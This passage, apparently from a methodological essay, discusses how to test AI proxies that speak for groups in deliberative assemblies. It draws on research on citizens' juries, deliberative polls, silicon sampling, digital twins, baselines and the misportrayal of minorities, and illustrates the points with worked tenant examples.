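Sending people a briefing and surveying them again is much cheaper than bringing them together for a weekend. If reading changes minds as much as talking does, an auditor could skip the meeting.

In January 2000, a citizens' jury of twelve people in Queensland, Australia, considered what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. They visited the road and heard witnesses before starting their formal discussion. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during this information phase than during the discussion. Jurors who had worried about damage to the coral reefs became less worried, and those who had thought the road vital for tourism and remote towns became less convinced of it. The discussion produced a change of similar size on only one statement, about whether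 any decision would leave the juror worse off. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation happens in people's heads, as they imagine other people's arguments.

Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, reply that jurors talked a lot during the information phase. They questioned witnesses, agreed on what to ask them and chatted over lunch, and nobody recorded what they said. The jurors also knew that they would soon have to defend their views, which may have made them think harder about what they heard. Landemore and Mercier draw on a theory that human reasoning evolved for persuading other people and judging their arguments. On this theory, someone thinking alone mostly finds reasons for what they already believe. In a group that disagrees, members do this for different sides, so everyone hears a fuller set of arguments.

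These objections undermine the claim that private reflection changed people's views, but they don't show that the formal discussion had more effect than it seemed to. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the measurement with more people, surveying 47 jurors four times in three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms. Average support for wind power, on a scale from −12 to 12, fell by 3.1 points during the day of evidence, hardly changed in the two or three weeks before the second meeting, and fell by another 0.8 points during the day of discussion.

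Other results suggest that discussion contributes to opinion change. Thompson and colleagues describe an Irish experiment in which a control group received the same information packs as the participants but never met, and changed its opinions less. According to Fishkin and colleagues, deliberative polls that tested information separately found that it produced little or no change on its own. One possible explanation for most of these findings is that people learn more from a briefing when they expect to argue about it. The jurors expected to do so during the information phase, but people who receive a booklet in the post do not.

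What people say to one another also seems to affect their views. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to code 6,232 statements from online discussions in 2021 involving 38 American colleges and universities. Groups whose members spoke more favourably about a proposal moved further towards it, especially when speakers supported their points with examples. The pattern also held for participants who said nothing on that proposal. This is a correlation, however, and the briefing may have changed people's opinions before they spoke.

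People can discuss issues with a chatbot instead of with each other. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,088 Americans were each assigned one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and most discussed policy proposals with it for about ten minutes. Across 65 proposals, average opinion shifts tended to go in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale in the polls, did not shrink in the chats (+0.03). The gap may have narrowed in the polls because participants met opponents in person, but the polls also lasted a weekend and differed from the chats in many other ways.

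A reference based only on a briefing may therefore show correctly which way average opinion moves but miss what happens between opposing groups. An auditor who can afford only a briefing should report the result as informed opinion and use it to test only how the proxy responds to a briefing.

### Who else is in the room

Discussion can also push people further apart. Like-minded groups tend to become more extreme, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the "law of group polarization". Landemore and Mercier summarise his two explanations. Members who already lean one way mostly argue for that side, so the others hear few opposing arguments. Members also want the group to think well of them, so they shift towards what seems to be its dominant view.

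For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Groups of about six people from the same city discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in anonymous answers, and members of the same group agreed with each other more than before.

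Landemore and Mercier respond that an exchange which doesn't weigh arguments on both sides isn't really deliberation. That may defend the ideal of deliberation, but it is little use to an auditor, who has to know what will happen in actual discussions. A more practical reply is that good design can weaken polarisation. *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä, describes a Finnish study that put people with similar views on immigration into moderated groups with balanced information. The groups did not polarise, and people who started out hostile to immigration became more tolerant. The membership of the groups still matters, though. Lindell cites Finnish research in which some participants moved in an anti-immigrant direction, and the researchers identified the small number of immigrants in the discussion groups as one important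 reason.

An auditor could easily create a like-minded group by accident, because the obvious reference for a tenants' proxy is a meeting of tenants. If the assembly also includes landlords and homeowners, the reference groups should have roughly the same mix, even though the auditor will count only the tenants' answers. With three tenants in each group of ten, the auditor needs 67 groups to hear from 200 tenants, which is a large part of why a good reference is expensive.

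The Scottish juries show the risk of relying on a single group. All three followed the same procedure, with a few changes of witness. Jurors in Aberfeldy, which already had a large wind farm nearby, moved from 4.3 to 2.3 on the wind-power scale, remaining in favour. Those in Helensburgh, where a developer was planning a wind farm, moved from 0.4 to −8.2. The planned wind farm may explain the difference, but each town had only one jury of 14 to 18 people, so nobody can separate the effect of the town from the effect of who was on the jury.

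### What averages hide

Suppose three tenants rate a plan 3, 5 and 7 before a meeting. If they rate it 4, 5 and 6 afterwards, they have kept their order and moved closer together. If they instead rate it 6, 5 and 4, the opponent and the supporter have changed places, but the average and the spread are the same as in the first case, so an auditor who looks only at averages can't tell the two meetings apart.

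Goyal and colleagues measure this reshuffling, which they call opinion mixing, with a statistic called Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of participants and asks whether the one who was more favourable before is still more favourable afterwards:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the reverse order

In the example, τ is 1 for the first outcome and −1 for the second. Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for two large online deliberative polls about technology policy. In the first, held in 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries deliberated and 6,101 controls only took the surveys. The deliberators had a lower τ than the controls, meaning more reshuffling, on 97 per cent of the questions in the first poll and 93 per cent in the second, held a year later.

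The pattern is consistent, but the difference is small. In the 2022 poll, the median τ was 0.25 for the deliberators and 0.30 for the controls, so about 62 per cent of pairs kept their order after deliberating, compared with 65 per cent among the controls, who only answered the survey twice. Much of the reshuffling therefore comes from the ordinary instability of survey answers, which limits how accurately any proxy could predict a named individual. The controls also became slightly more alike on nearly every question, while the deliberators grew further apart on 39 per cent of them. Without a control group, an auditor might have attributed convergence to deliberation when it came from repeating the survey.

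Averages also say nothing about whether people's conclusions fit their reasons. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, developed the Deliberative Reason Index to measure this. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, such as whether the Bloomfield Track damages the reefs, and rank a handful of policy options. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation for the statements and another for the rankings. They then measure how far the two are from being equal:

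distance = |correlation on statements − correlation on options| ÷ √2

Two jurors with correlations of 0.8 on the statements and −0.2 on the options have a distance of 0.71. They see the problem similarly but want different things done about it, which suggests that something other than their stated reasons is driving their choices. Two jurors whose correlations are both −0.3 have a distance of zero, because they disagree about the options as much as about the problem. The index combines these distances so that a more consistent group scores higher and a random pattern scores about zero.

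The Queensland jury's index rose from −0.07 to 0.49, an extreme case. Niemeyer and colleagues think that slogans from both sides of the public dispute had split people who largely agreed about the road itself. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied. Preparing the group made the biggest difference, especially when members worked out their own rules for the discussion. Longer forums did not score higher. The index doesn't measure whether a group's shared beliefs are true, so jurors who had all accepted the same false claim about the reefs could still score well.

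The index is a good argument for auditors to ask about reasons as well as support. A tenants' proxy might correctly predict 54 per cent support but argue for the wrong amendments because it attributes that support to concern about the climate, when most supporters just want a warmer bedroom.

### Estimating informed opinion without a meeting

Political scientists have a much cheaper substitute for deliberation, which they call "enlightened preferences". It needs only one survey that includes a short knowledge quiz. The researcher estimates how answers vary with knowledge among people of the same background, then calculates what each group would say if everyone in it had the top quiz score. In its simplest form, the model is:

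support = a + b × knowledge + c × group + d × (knowledge × group)

Knowledge is scored from 0 to 1, and the last term lets its effect differ between groups. Suppose the survey shows that 30 per cent of tenants with a score of 0 support the insulation plan, and 50 per cent of those with a score of 1. If tenants score 0.3 on average, the model estimates their current support as 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 36 per cent. Setting everyone's score to 1 raises the estimate to 50 per cent.

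Larry Bartels used this approach in *Uninformed Votes* (1996) to study six American presidential elections. He estimated that incumbents did almost 5 percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Scott Althaus applied the idea to policy questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) and found that the simulated opinions often differed from the real ones, sometimes by enough to change which side had the majority.

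The main weakness is that knowledge isn't assigned at random. Tenants who do well on a quiz about housing policy may also have more free time, belong to a tenants' union or have had a dispute with their landlord. The model adjusts for things like age and income, but if it omits other differences like these, its estimate of the effect of learning may instead reflect the opinions of people who follow politics.

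The quiz may also test the wrong knowledge. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens gave some survey respondents specific facts, such as that foreign aid is a tiny part of the American budget. These facts changed policy preferences, especially among people who already had a lot of general political knowledge. So even the people who scored highest on general knowledge had been missing relevant facts, and a model that estimates what everyone would think with that much general knowledge would not have predicted the change.

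Most importantly, the method assumes that deliberation makes people resemble the best-informed members of their own group. On disputed issues in the United States, well-informed Democrats and Republicans are often further apart than poorly informed ones, but the Democrats and Republicans who deliberated in Dallas mostly moved closer together. On the proposals where they did, the estimate of enlightened preferences could predict change in the wrong direction. A proxy prompted to answer as a "well-informed tenant" could make the same error. The estimate is a useful second baseline alongside the no-change prediction, but it shouldn't be the standard the proxy has to meet.

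### The people who never come

The human deliberation used to check an AI proxy can exclude some of the people the proxy speaks for. America in One Room included only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part in discussing whether they should have to leave the country before applying to return legally. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them, and Republican support for the proposal fell from 79 to 40 per cent. This is good evidence of what voters think after deliberating, but it can't validate a proxy for undocumented immigrants. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* speculates that deliberation would affect unregistered citizens at least as much as registered ones, but the study had no unregistered participants, so it couldn't test this.

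Refusals and walkouts can distort a reference in a less visible way. Niemeyer and colleagues report that people who wanted direct influence were put off a Swedish forum because it was unlikely to affect policy. An auditor's reference meeting has the same disadvantage, since it decides nothing. At a forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics left once they saw that they would not prevail, and the quality of the group's reasoning, as measured by the index, then improved. A reference based on the people who stayed would have looked better because the dissenters had left.

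Suppose an auditor surveys 1,000 tenants about the insulation plan and invites them all to a meeting, and 200 come. Those 200 were already keener on the plan than the tenants who stayed away. At the meeting, 90 per cent of the plan's supporters keep their view and 20 per cent of the other attendees switch to supporting it. The table uses three possible rates of switching for the 800 who stayed away, on the assumption that 90 per cent of the supporters among them would also have kept their view.

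| Support for the plan | 200 who came | 800 who stayed away | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| After, if 20% of the others at home would have switched | 62% | 41% | 45% |
| After, if none would have switched | 62% | 27% | 34% |
| After, if 40% would have switched | 62% | 55% | 56% |

The meeting result alone, 62 per cent, suggests a clear majority. Adjusting for initial opinions lowers the estimate to a minority, though the remaining uncertainty is wide enough to include either result. A proxy that forecast 62 per cent would match the reference exactly but could still be almost 30 points too high for the tenants it represents. Inviting more of the kind of people who are willing to take part would make the 62 per cent more precise but would not narrow the range in the last column.

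Better recruitment can reduce the problem. Recruiters for the Scottish juries approached people face to face and described the topic only as "environmental issues", so that strong opinions about wind farms would not affect who accepted. Each juror received £70 for the first day and £100 for the second. An auditor can also re-invite a random sample of the tenants who refused and make it much easier for them to attend, with higher pay, childcare or a session at their workplace. If 60 of them come and switch at about the same rate as the first 200, the middle estimate of 45 per cent becomes more believable. The considered views of those who refuse again remain unknown, and the auditor should report their number next to the proxy's score.

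## Testing the proxy against current opinion

A proxy that gets a group's current opinion wrong will rarely predict its considered view correctly. In the night-shift example, Proxy B predicted the change correctly but ended 20 points too high because it had started that much too high. It could have reached the right figure only by also underestimating the change by 20 points, and two such errors can't be relied on to cancel out.

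This test is also the cheapest, since it requires a survey but no meeting. If the auditor uses the questionnaire that members would fill in before a deliberation, the same answers can later serve as the baseline for measuring change. Passing the test is evidence only of static fidelity, but if the proxy fails, the auditor may not need to pay for a weekend's deliberation.

### Measures of static fidelity

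Accuracy per person is the share of members whose exact answer the proxy predicts, so each surveyed member needs their own proxy. If 36 of 100 tenants support the insulation plan, 64 oppose it and the proxies predict 62 of the 100 answers correctly, accuracy is 62 per cent, which is lower than the 64 per cent that answering "oppose" for everybody would score.

Distance between distributions compares the share of people choosing each option, regardless of who gave which answer. In this invented example, the tenants had four options.

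| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 10% | 26% | 34% | 30% |
| Proxies | 0% | 36% | 64% | 0% |

The total variation distance, which Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) use in *Speak vs. Know*, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

distance = ½ × (10 + 10 + 30 + 30) = 40 points

The headline figure is 36 per cent in favour in both rows, even though 40 of every 100 answers are in the wrong place. Total variation treats all misplaced answers alike, while the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance also counts how many steps along the scale each one is misplaced. If a proxy moves 10 of every 100 answers from "strongly support" to "support", the distance is 0.1 steps per person. If it moves them to "strongly oppose", the distance is 0.3. Total variation is 10 points in both cases.

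The most accurate guesses about individuals can increase the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of opinion. When a proxy has no information that distinguishes one tenant from another, its best guess for each is "oppose", which is right 64 per cent of the time but predicts no supporters. Labelling 36 tenants at random as supporters reproduces the distribution but gets only about 54 per cent of individuals right (0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36).

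Proxies can also match members on each question separately and still combine the answers wrongly. Suppose half of the tenants want a cap on rents and half want more cycle lanes. With even splits, the correlation between the two questions is the share of people who answer both the same way minus the share who answer them differently. If 30 of 100 tenants want both measures and 30 want neither, the correlation is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.2. If 45 of 100 proxies want both and 45 want neither, it is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8. An assembly relying on the proxies would then believe that 45 per cent of tenants want both measures, when only 30 per cent do. To check a full questionnaire, the auditor calculates the correlation for every pair of questions among members and among proxies, and compares the two sets.

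### The human ceiling

People don't always repeat their own answers. Some change their minds, some misread the question and some never had a firm opinion. It would be unfair to expect a proxy to predict an answer that the person might not give again, so researchers ask people the same questions twice, often two weeks apart, and use their consistency as a ceiling:

normalised accuracy = proxy's accuracy ÷ people's agreement with their own earlier answers

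If tenants repeat 80 per cent of their answers and the proxies match 68 per cent, the proxies' normalised accuracy is 85 per cent (68 ÷ 80). Toubia (2025) cites a similar calculation for Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building "digital twins" of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins' raw accuracy was 72 per cent, and their normalised accuracy was 88 per cent.

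A proxy can exceed the ceiling. Suppose a tenant answers more or less at random but says "oppose" nine times out of ten. Two of her answers agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a proxy that always answers "oppose" matches her 90 per cent of the time. Normalised accuracy can therefore exceed 100 per cent, and a proxy that scores close to 100 may still lack information about its constituents.

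A proxy can't be expected to estimate a group's percentages or correlations better than a second sample of humans would. Two random surveys of 400 tenants each could easily differ by 6 points on the insulation plan, so a proxy that is 6 points off has done about as well as a repeat survey. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, set such a benchmark by repeatedly resampling a survey of 9,249 Americans' musical tastes. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as the same respondents. The simulated people liked too many genres, and the links between genres, such as whether fans of classic rock also like blues, bore little relation to those among real listeners.

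### From demographic profiles to interviews

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 backstories based on the demographic details of respondents to the American National Election Studies, and had it answer as those people. For the 2012 presidential election, as Ma and colleagues recount, the simulated respondents' average probability of voting for Mitt Romney was 39.1 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent for the real respondents. In their most demanding test, Argyle and colleagues gave the model eleven of a person's answers and had it supply a twelfth. Even then, they compared patterns across the whole sample and acknowledged that they did not check whether each person's answer was right.

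In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, an influential 2024 critique, James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo simulate survey answers from the profiles of respondents from 2016 and 2020. Every simulated average for feelings towards social and political groups fell within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a generous margin, since roughly two thirds of individual answers usually lie that close to the average. The simulated answers also varied less than the human ones, and statistical analyses of the two often led to different conclusions.

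The best evidence that a model can represent particular people comes from a study that gave it far more information about them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. In the study's original results, as summarised in *Identity from the Outside* (2026), agents given the interview transcripts matched participants' answers about 85 per cent as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic details reached about 70 per cent on the same measure.

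In a later revision, Park and colleagues reran the agents on Claude Opus 5.5 and compared them with several other predictors on 150 GSS questions. The first column of figures comes from the study, and the other two are calculated from it. The last column places each method's score on a scale from 59.3, the score for giving everybody the most common answer, to 79.5, people's own consistency.

| Method | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
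|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent with demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Decision trees trained on survey answers | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on interviews and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

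Normalised accuracy makes weak methods look good. A rule that ignores individuals scores 75 per cent, so a score of 87 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The last column shows more clearly that demographic details add almost nothing, that an interview closes half the gap, and that an interview combined with survey answers closes two thirds. The decision trees and the fine-tuned model had an advantage over the prompted agents because they learned from other participants' answers to the same questions they had to predict.

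Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. This is legitimate for a proxy, since an interview is meant to find out what someone thinks, but accuracy will probably be lower on topics the interview never covered. A shorter interview may be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript.

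The agents did no better than guessing the sample average when predicting how people would behave in five economic games with real money, such as sharing a sum with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 for every kind of prompted agent, compared with 0.28 for the sample average and 0.21 for people's own second attempt. An agent that has passed a test on survey answers therefore needs a separate test before it divides a budget on someone's behalf.

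### Fine-tuning on Brazilian policy choices

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested something closer to a voting proxy in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, the Brazilian study that Lazar and Manuali discuss. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a list of 67 in the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. One choice was between action against tax evasion and further privatisation. The researchers fine-tuned four models on the choices and demographic details of half the volunteers, then used them to predict the choices of the other half.

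Llama-2 7B predicted 77 per cent of the choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B about 70 per cent each. Guessing would score 50 per cent. BERT, an older and smaller language model that the researchers included for comparison, scored 51 per cent, which makes it a very weak baseline. A better baseline would be a rule that always picks whichever proposal the first half of the volunteers had chosen more often, since a model could score well above 50 per cent by learning only which proposals are popular.

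Gudiño and colleagues used a tougher comparison for the group results. For each proposal, they calculated a win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. They then checked how closely win rates from a small random sample tracked those of all 267 volunteers, with and without a model's predictions for additional people. With a sample of 5 per cent, or about 13 people, the predictions raised the R² (the share of the variation in win rates that the estimate explains) from about 0.30 to about 0.75. The advantage disappeared once the sample covered 30 to 40 per cent of the volunteers. Changing which demographic details the models received made little difference to these estimates, which would also make sense if the models had mostly learned which proposals were popular. The results can't be generalised to all Brazilians, because the volunteers were not a representative sample. All four models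 are also now several generations old.

### Comparisons with simple statistics

Later studies chose their baselines more carefully. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models with a "demographic lookup", a table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. They used ten questions from the GSS and sixteen from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half.

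On the American questions, the lookup was right 58.9 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied with it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, beat both with 62.2 per cent. On the international questions, the lookup scored about 39 per cent and the models between 17 and 28. The models still did worse when near misses earned partial credit. But when Chen and colleagues had the models estimate the percentage choosing each option, their estimates for the American public as a whole were very close to the real distribution. A model can therefore estimate a group's opinions well while providing no useful information about its individual members.

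The lookup needs thousands of human answers to the same question, which a real proxy's makers may not have. If nobody has asked tenants about the insulation plan, there is no table to consult, and a model that could perform as well as one would be useful. But the auditor can confirm that the model performs that well only on questions for which a table exists.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, ran a test closer to what a proxy does when it faces a new question. They used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. A model received each respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, along with the population's overall answer distributions, and predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, received the same details and answers but also trained on about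 960 other respondents' answers to the 14 questions.

| Method | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression on demographic details | 47.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |

As in the study by Park and colleagues, demographic details helped very little, and nearly all the useful information came from people's other answers. Performance also varied widely between topics. On which party would best improve welfare, the language models averaged 67 per cent and the random forest 66. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the language models scored 23 per cent and the random forest 56. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on this subject. It is Taiwan's central political dispute, so a proxy that fails on it could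 hardly represent anyone in a debate about relations with China.

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), Lam, Voo and Ma had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions about immigration and ethics as each of 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, 30 times per person. The averages were moderately accurate, but opinions varied too little. The researchers also mapped which answers tended to go together, and the simulated map looked little like the real one. Asking all the questions in one prompt worked at least as well as asking them separately and cost half as much. The human answers date from between 2017 and 2022, so real changes in opinion may account for part of the mismatch. Still, the problem with combinations of answers also appears outside Singapore. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), every model covered the range of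 real respondents less well than a baseline that drew each answer independently.

### How free choices change the result

Building a proxy requires choosing the model, the wording, the personal details in the prompt and the settings, and there is seldom a strong reason to prefer one combination to another. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tested how much these choices matter, using 85 people's answers to two psychological scales, one on racial preference and one on the belief that people get what they deserve. He simulated those people in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail and whether the prompt contained one question or many. The versions differed widely in how well they ranked the participants, reproduced the distribution of scores and recovered the correlation between the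 scales. Versions that did well on one of these measures often did badly on another.

Cummins also repeated, with 66 alternative set-ups, the test in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 supply a twelfth answer. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so researchers using the same human data could have reported anything from a failure to a striking success. The first part of his study is small, and both parts rely mostly on models that are now outdated. A newer model might narrow the range, but an auditor would have to measure that.

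This flexibility is a particular problem when the proxy's makers run their own test. If a useless proxy has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, twenty independent attempts give it a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. Even honest makers can get a false pass this way if they keep adjusting the prompt until the results look right.

### Running the test

The auditor first needs questions whose answers the model cannot have seen. Results from the GSS and the World Values Survey are public, and the model may have been trained on them. The safest course is to write new questions on the assembly's topic and survey a random sample of members after the model's training has ended. The auditor can include a few older questions to see whether the proxy does better on them. If the proxy's prompt contains members' survey answers or interviews, the auditor also removes test questions that restate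 something in the prompt.

Before anyone looks at the new answers, the auditor writes down the exact model version, prompt, settings, measures and pass mark, and posts the plan publicly. The makers can tune the proxy freely on a separate set of practice questions, but they get only one attempt at the real test. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) is an example of a preregistered, prospective validation. Partial registration is common and easy to miss. Park and colleagues registered their main measures and core analyses in advance, but later added their best prompted agents, which combined interviews with survey answers.

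The auditor then asks the proxy each question several times in the same form, to measure how much its answers vary by chance. The auditor also asks it with the options reversed, the question reworded and the personal details in a different format, and reports the range across these versions, not just the best result. Refusals and unreadable answers count as errors. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B failed to give usable percentages for 57 per cent of the American prompts, and counting those failures cut its accuracy from 51 to 22 per cent.

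The test should also use the kind of output that people will rely on. Liu and colleagues had three open models estimate the percentage of a country's people who would choose each option, then compared these estimates with the models' answers when they had to choose one. For 37 per cent of World Values Survey questions, the model chose a different option from the one it had given the highest percentage. Accurate percentage estimates are therefore weak evidence that a proxy will vote as its group would.

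Finally, the proxy has to beat simple baselines on the same people and questions. For individuals, these are the most common answer, the demographic lookup and a simple statistical model. For a group, the obvious baseline is its past average. If 33 per cent of tenants backed a similar plan last year and 36 per cent back this one, last year's figure is 3 points off. A proxy that predicts 41 per cent is 5 points off, so it has added nothing. Because either could win on a single question by luck, the auditor compares average errors over many questions and calculates a margin of error for the difference. Sonnet, for example, tied with the lookup, scoring 0.1 points lower with a 95 per cent interval from −2.8 to +2.2 for the difference.

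Another useful baseline is an even split across the answer options. Liu and colleagues found that estimates from OLMo-3.1-32B matched Mongolians' answers better than those of all but one of 66 countries and territories, even though the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so an even split scores well there.

### Signs of failure

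The easiest fault to spot in a proxy is that its answers vary too little. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, answers from agents with only demographic details had a standard deviation 70 per cent as large as people's, and adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 87 per cent. In a Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that digital twins estimated American public opinion poorly. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, from the same project, adds that the twins made some answers look nearly universal. An assembly that hears from such a proxy may conclude that a group has no important internal disagreement.

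The random forest in Taiwan also produced too little variation. The standard deviation of its answers was 72 per cent as large as people's, compared with 84 per cent for the language model Qwen3.5. Any method that gives its single best guess for each person will tend to leave out unusual answers. If the proxy only has to represent individuals, some narrowing may be acceptable for the sake of accuracy. If it describes a group, its makers should draw answers in proportion to their probability and test the result again.

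Sensitivity to option order is harder to excuse, because the order carries no information about the person. When Chen and colleagues reversed it, Sonnet 4.6 changed 9.8 per cent of its answers to the American questions and Haiku 4.5 changed 10.8 per cent. Repeating the same prompt changed only 1.1 and 2.6 per cent, respectively. On the international questions, where the models were least accurate, reversing the order changed 14 and 23 per cent. In a close vote, the person who orders the options on the ballot could therefore determine how such a proxy votes.

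A proxy may also succeed only on questions that pollsters ask all the time. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that their twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. Their company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. But Gallup, which is developing agents from about 1,000 interviews, also reports that its early results were most accurate on topics close to those covered in the interviews. Assemblies mostly discuss plans that few people have heard of, so the auditor should give the most weight to the least familiar questions.

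## Testing for misrepresented minorities

A proxy can pass a test on current opinion because it is right about most members, even if it is badly wrong about a small group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tenants are over 75. They support the insulation plan more than younger tenants do, because they spend most of the day in cold flats. Three hypothetical proxies all estimate total support for the plan correctly.

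| Support for the plan | 100 tenants over 75 | 900 younger tenants | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 54% | 34% | 36% |
| Proxy C | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Proxy D | 81% | 31% | 36% |
| Proxy E | 18% | 38% | 36% |

The error in the total is each group's error multiplied by its share of the members:

total error = 0.1 × error for older tenants + 0.9 × error for younger tenants

For Proxy C this gives 0.1 × (−18) + 0.9 × 2 = 0. Even when the errors don't cancel, a 30-point error about a tenth of the members moves the total by 3 points, which is within the sampling error of a survey of 400 people. Proxy C misses the difference between the groups, Proxy D exaggerates it and Proxy E reverses it. An assembly that relied on Proxy E would conclude that older tenants are the plan's main opponents.

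### Members and their imitators

A proxy misportrays a group when it describes the group as outsiders see it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests for this using answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, were told to speak from the perspective of each identity. The questions covered what life is like for such a person, their views on political issues such as immigration, and how they would judge or rewrite short texts.

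The main comparison uses Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. After deleting words that named the identity, the researchers took each model answer and found the nearest answer from a member and the nearest imitation by an outsider. The test comes down to a subtraction:

misportrayal = average distance to nearest member − average distance to nearest imitator

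A positive result means the model sounds more like the outsiders. Using the nearest answer is sensible because members disagree. A model answer that closely matches one blind person's view of immigration shouldn't be scored lower for being far from another's.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other measures of similarity. On the question about daily life, this gave 24 comparisons for each identity (six measures for each of four models). The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the worst results were for non-binary people (32 of 48), followed by people with impaired vision and Generation Z (27 each) and women (26). They found no such effect on the tasks of judging and rewriting texts. These counts make the evidence look stronger than it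 is, because all six measures score the same answers. But the problem is easy to recognise in individual answers. For example, when GPT-4 answered about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because training text rarely records who wrote it, and text that mentions an identity may well come from an outsider. White Americans seldom mention being White, while outsiders write a great deal about blind and non-binary people. This would explain why the models did badly on such different groups, though Wang and colleagues did not examine the training text. They expect the problem to persist in any model trained mainly to predict online text. They ran their experiments in July and August 2023, so the results describe an earlier generation of models, and an auditor needs to repeat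 the test on the model in use.

It also matters who would speak for the group if the proxy didn't. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that people became much less accurate when they predicted the judgments of the other gender, especially when women predicted men's. GPT-OSS 120B's error stayed fairly stable across the two groups. An assembly of younger people guessing what older tenants want might therefore do worse than a model. However, this result concerns the kind of judgment on which Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal, so it may not carry over to political opinions or accounts of daily life.

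For the tenants, an auditor could ask 100 people over 75 to explain their view of the plan, and 100 younger tenants to write what they think an older tenant would say. It also helps to split the older tenants' answers into two halves and measure the distance between them. If the proxy's answers are at least as close to one half as the other half is, the proxy has done as well as this test can show.

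### Flattening and caricature

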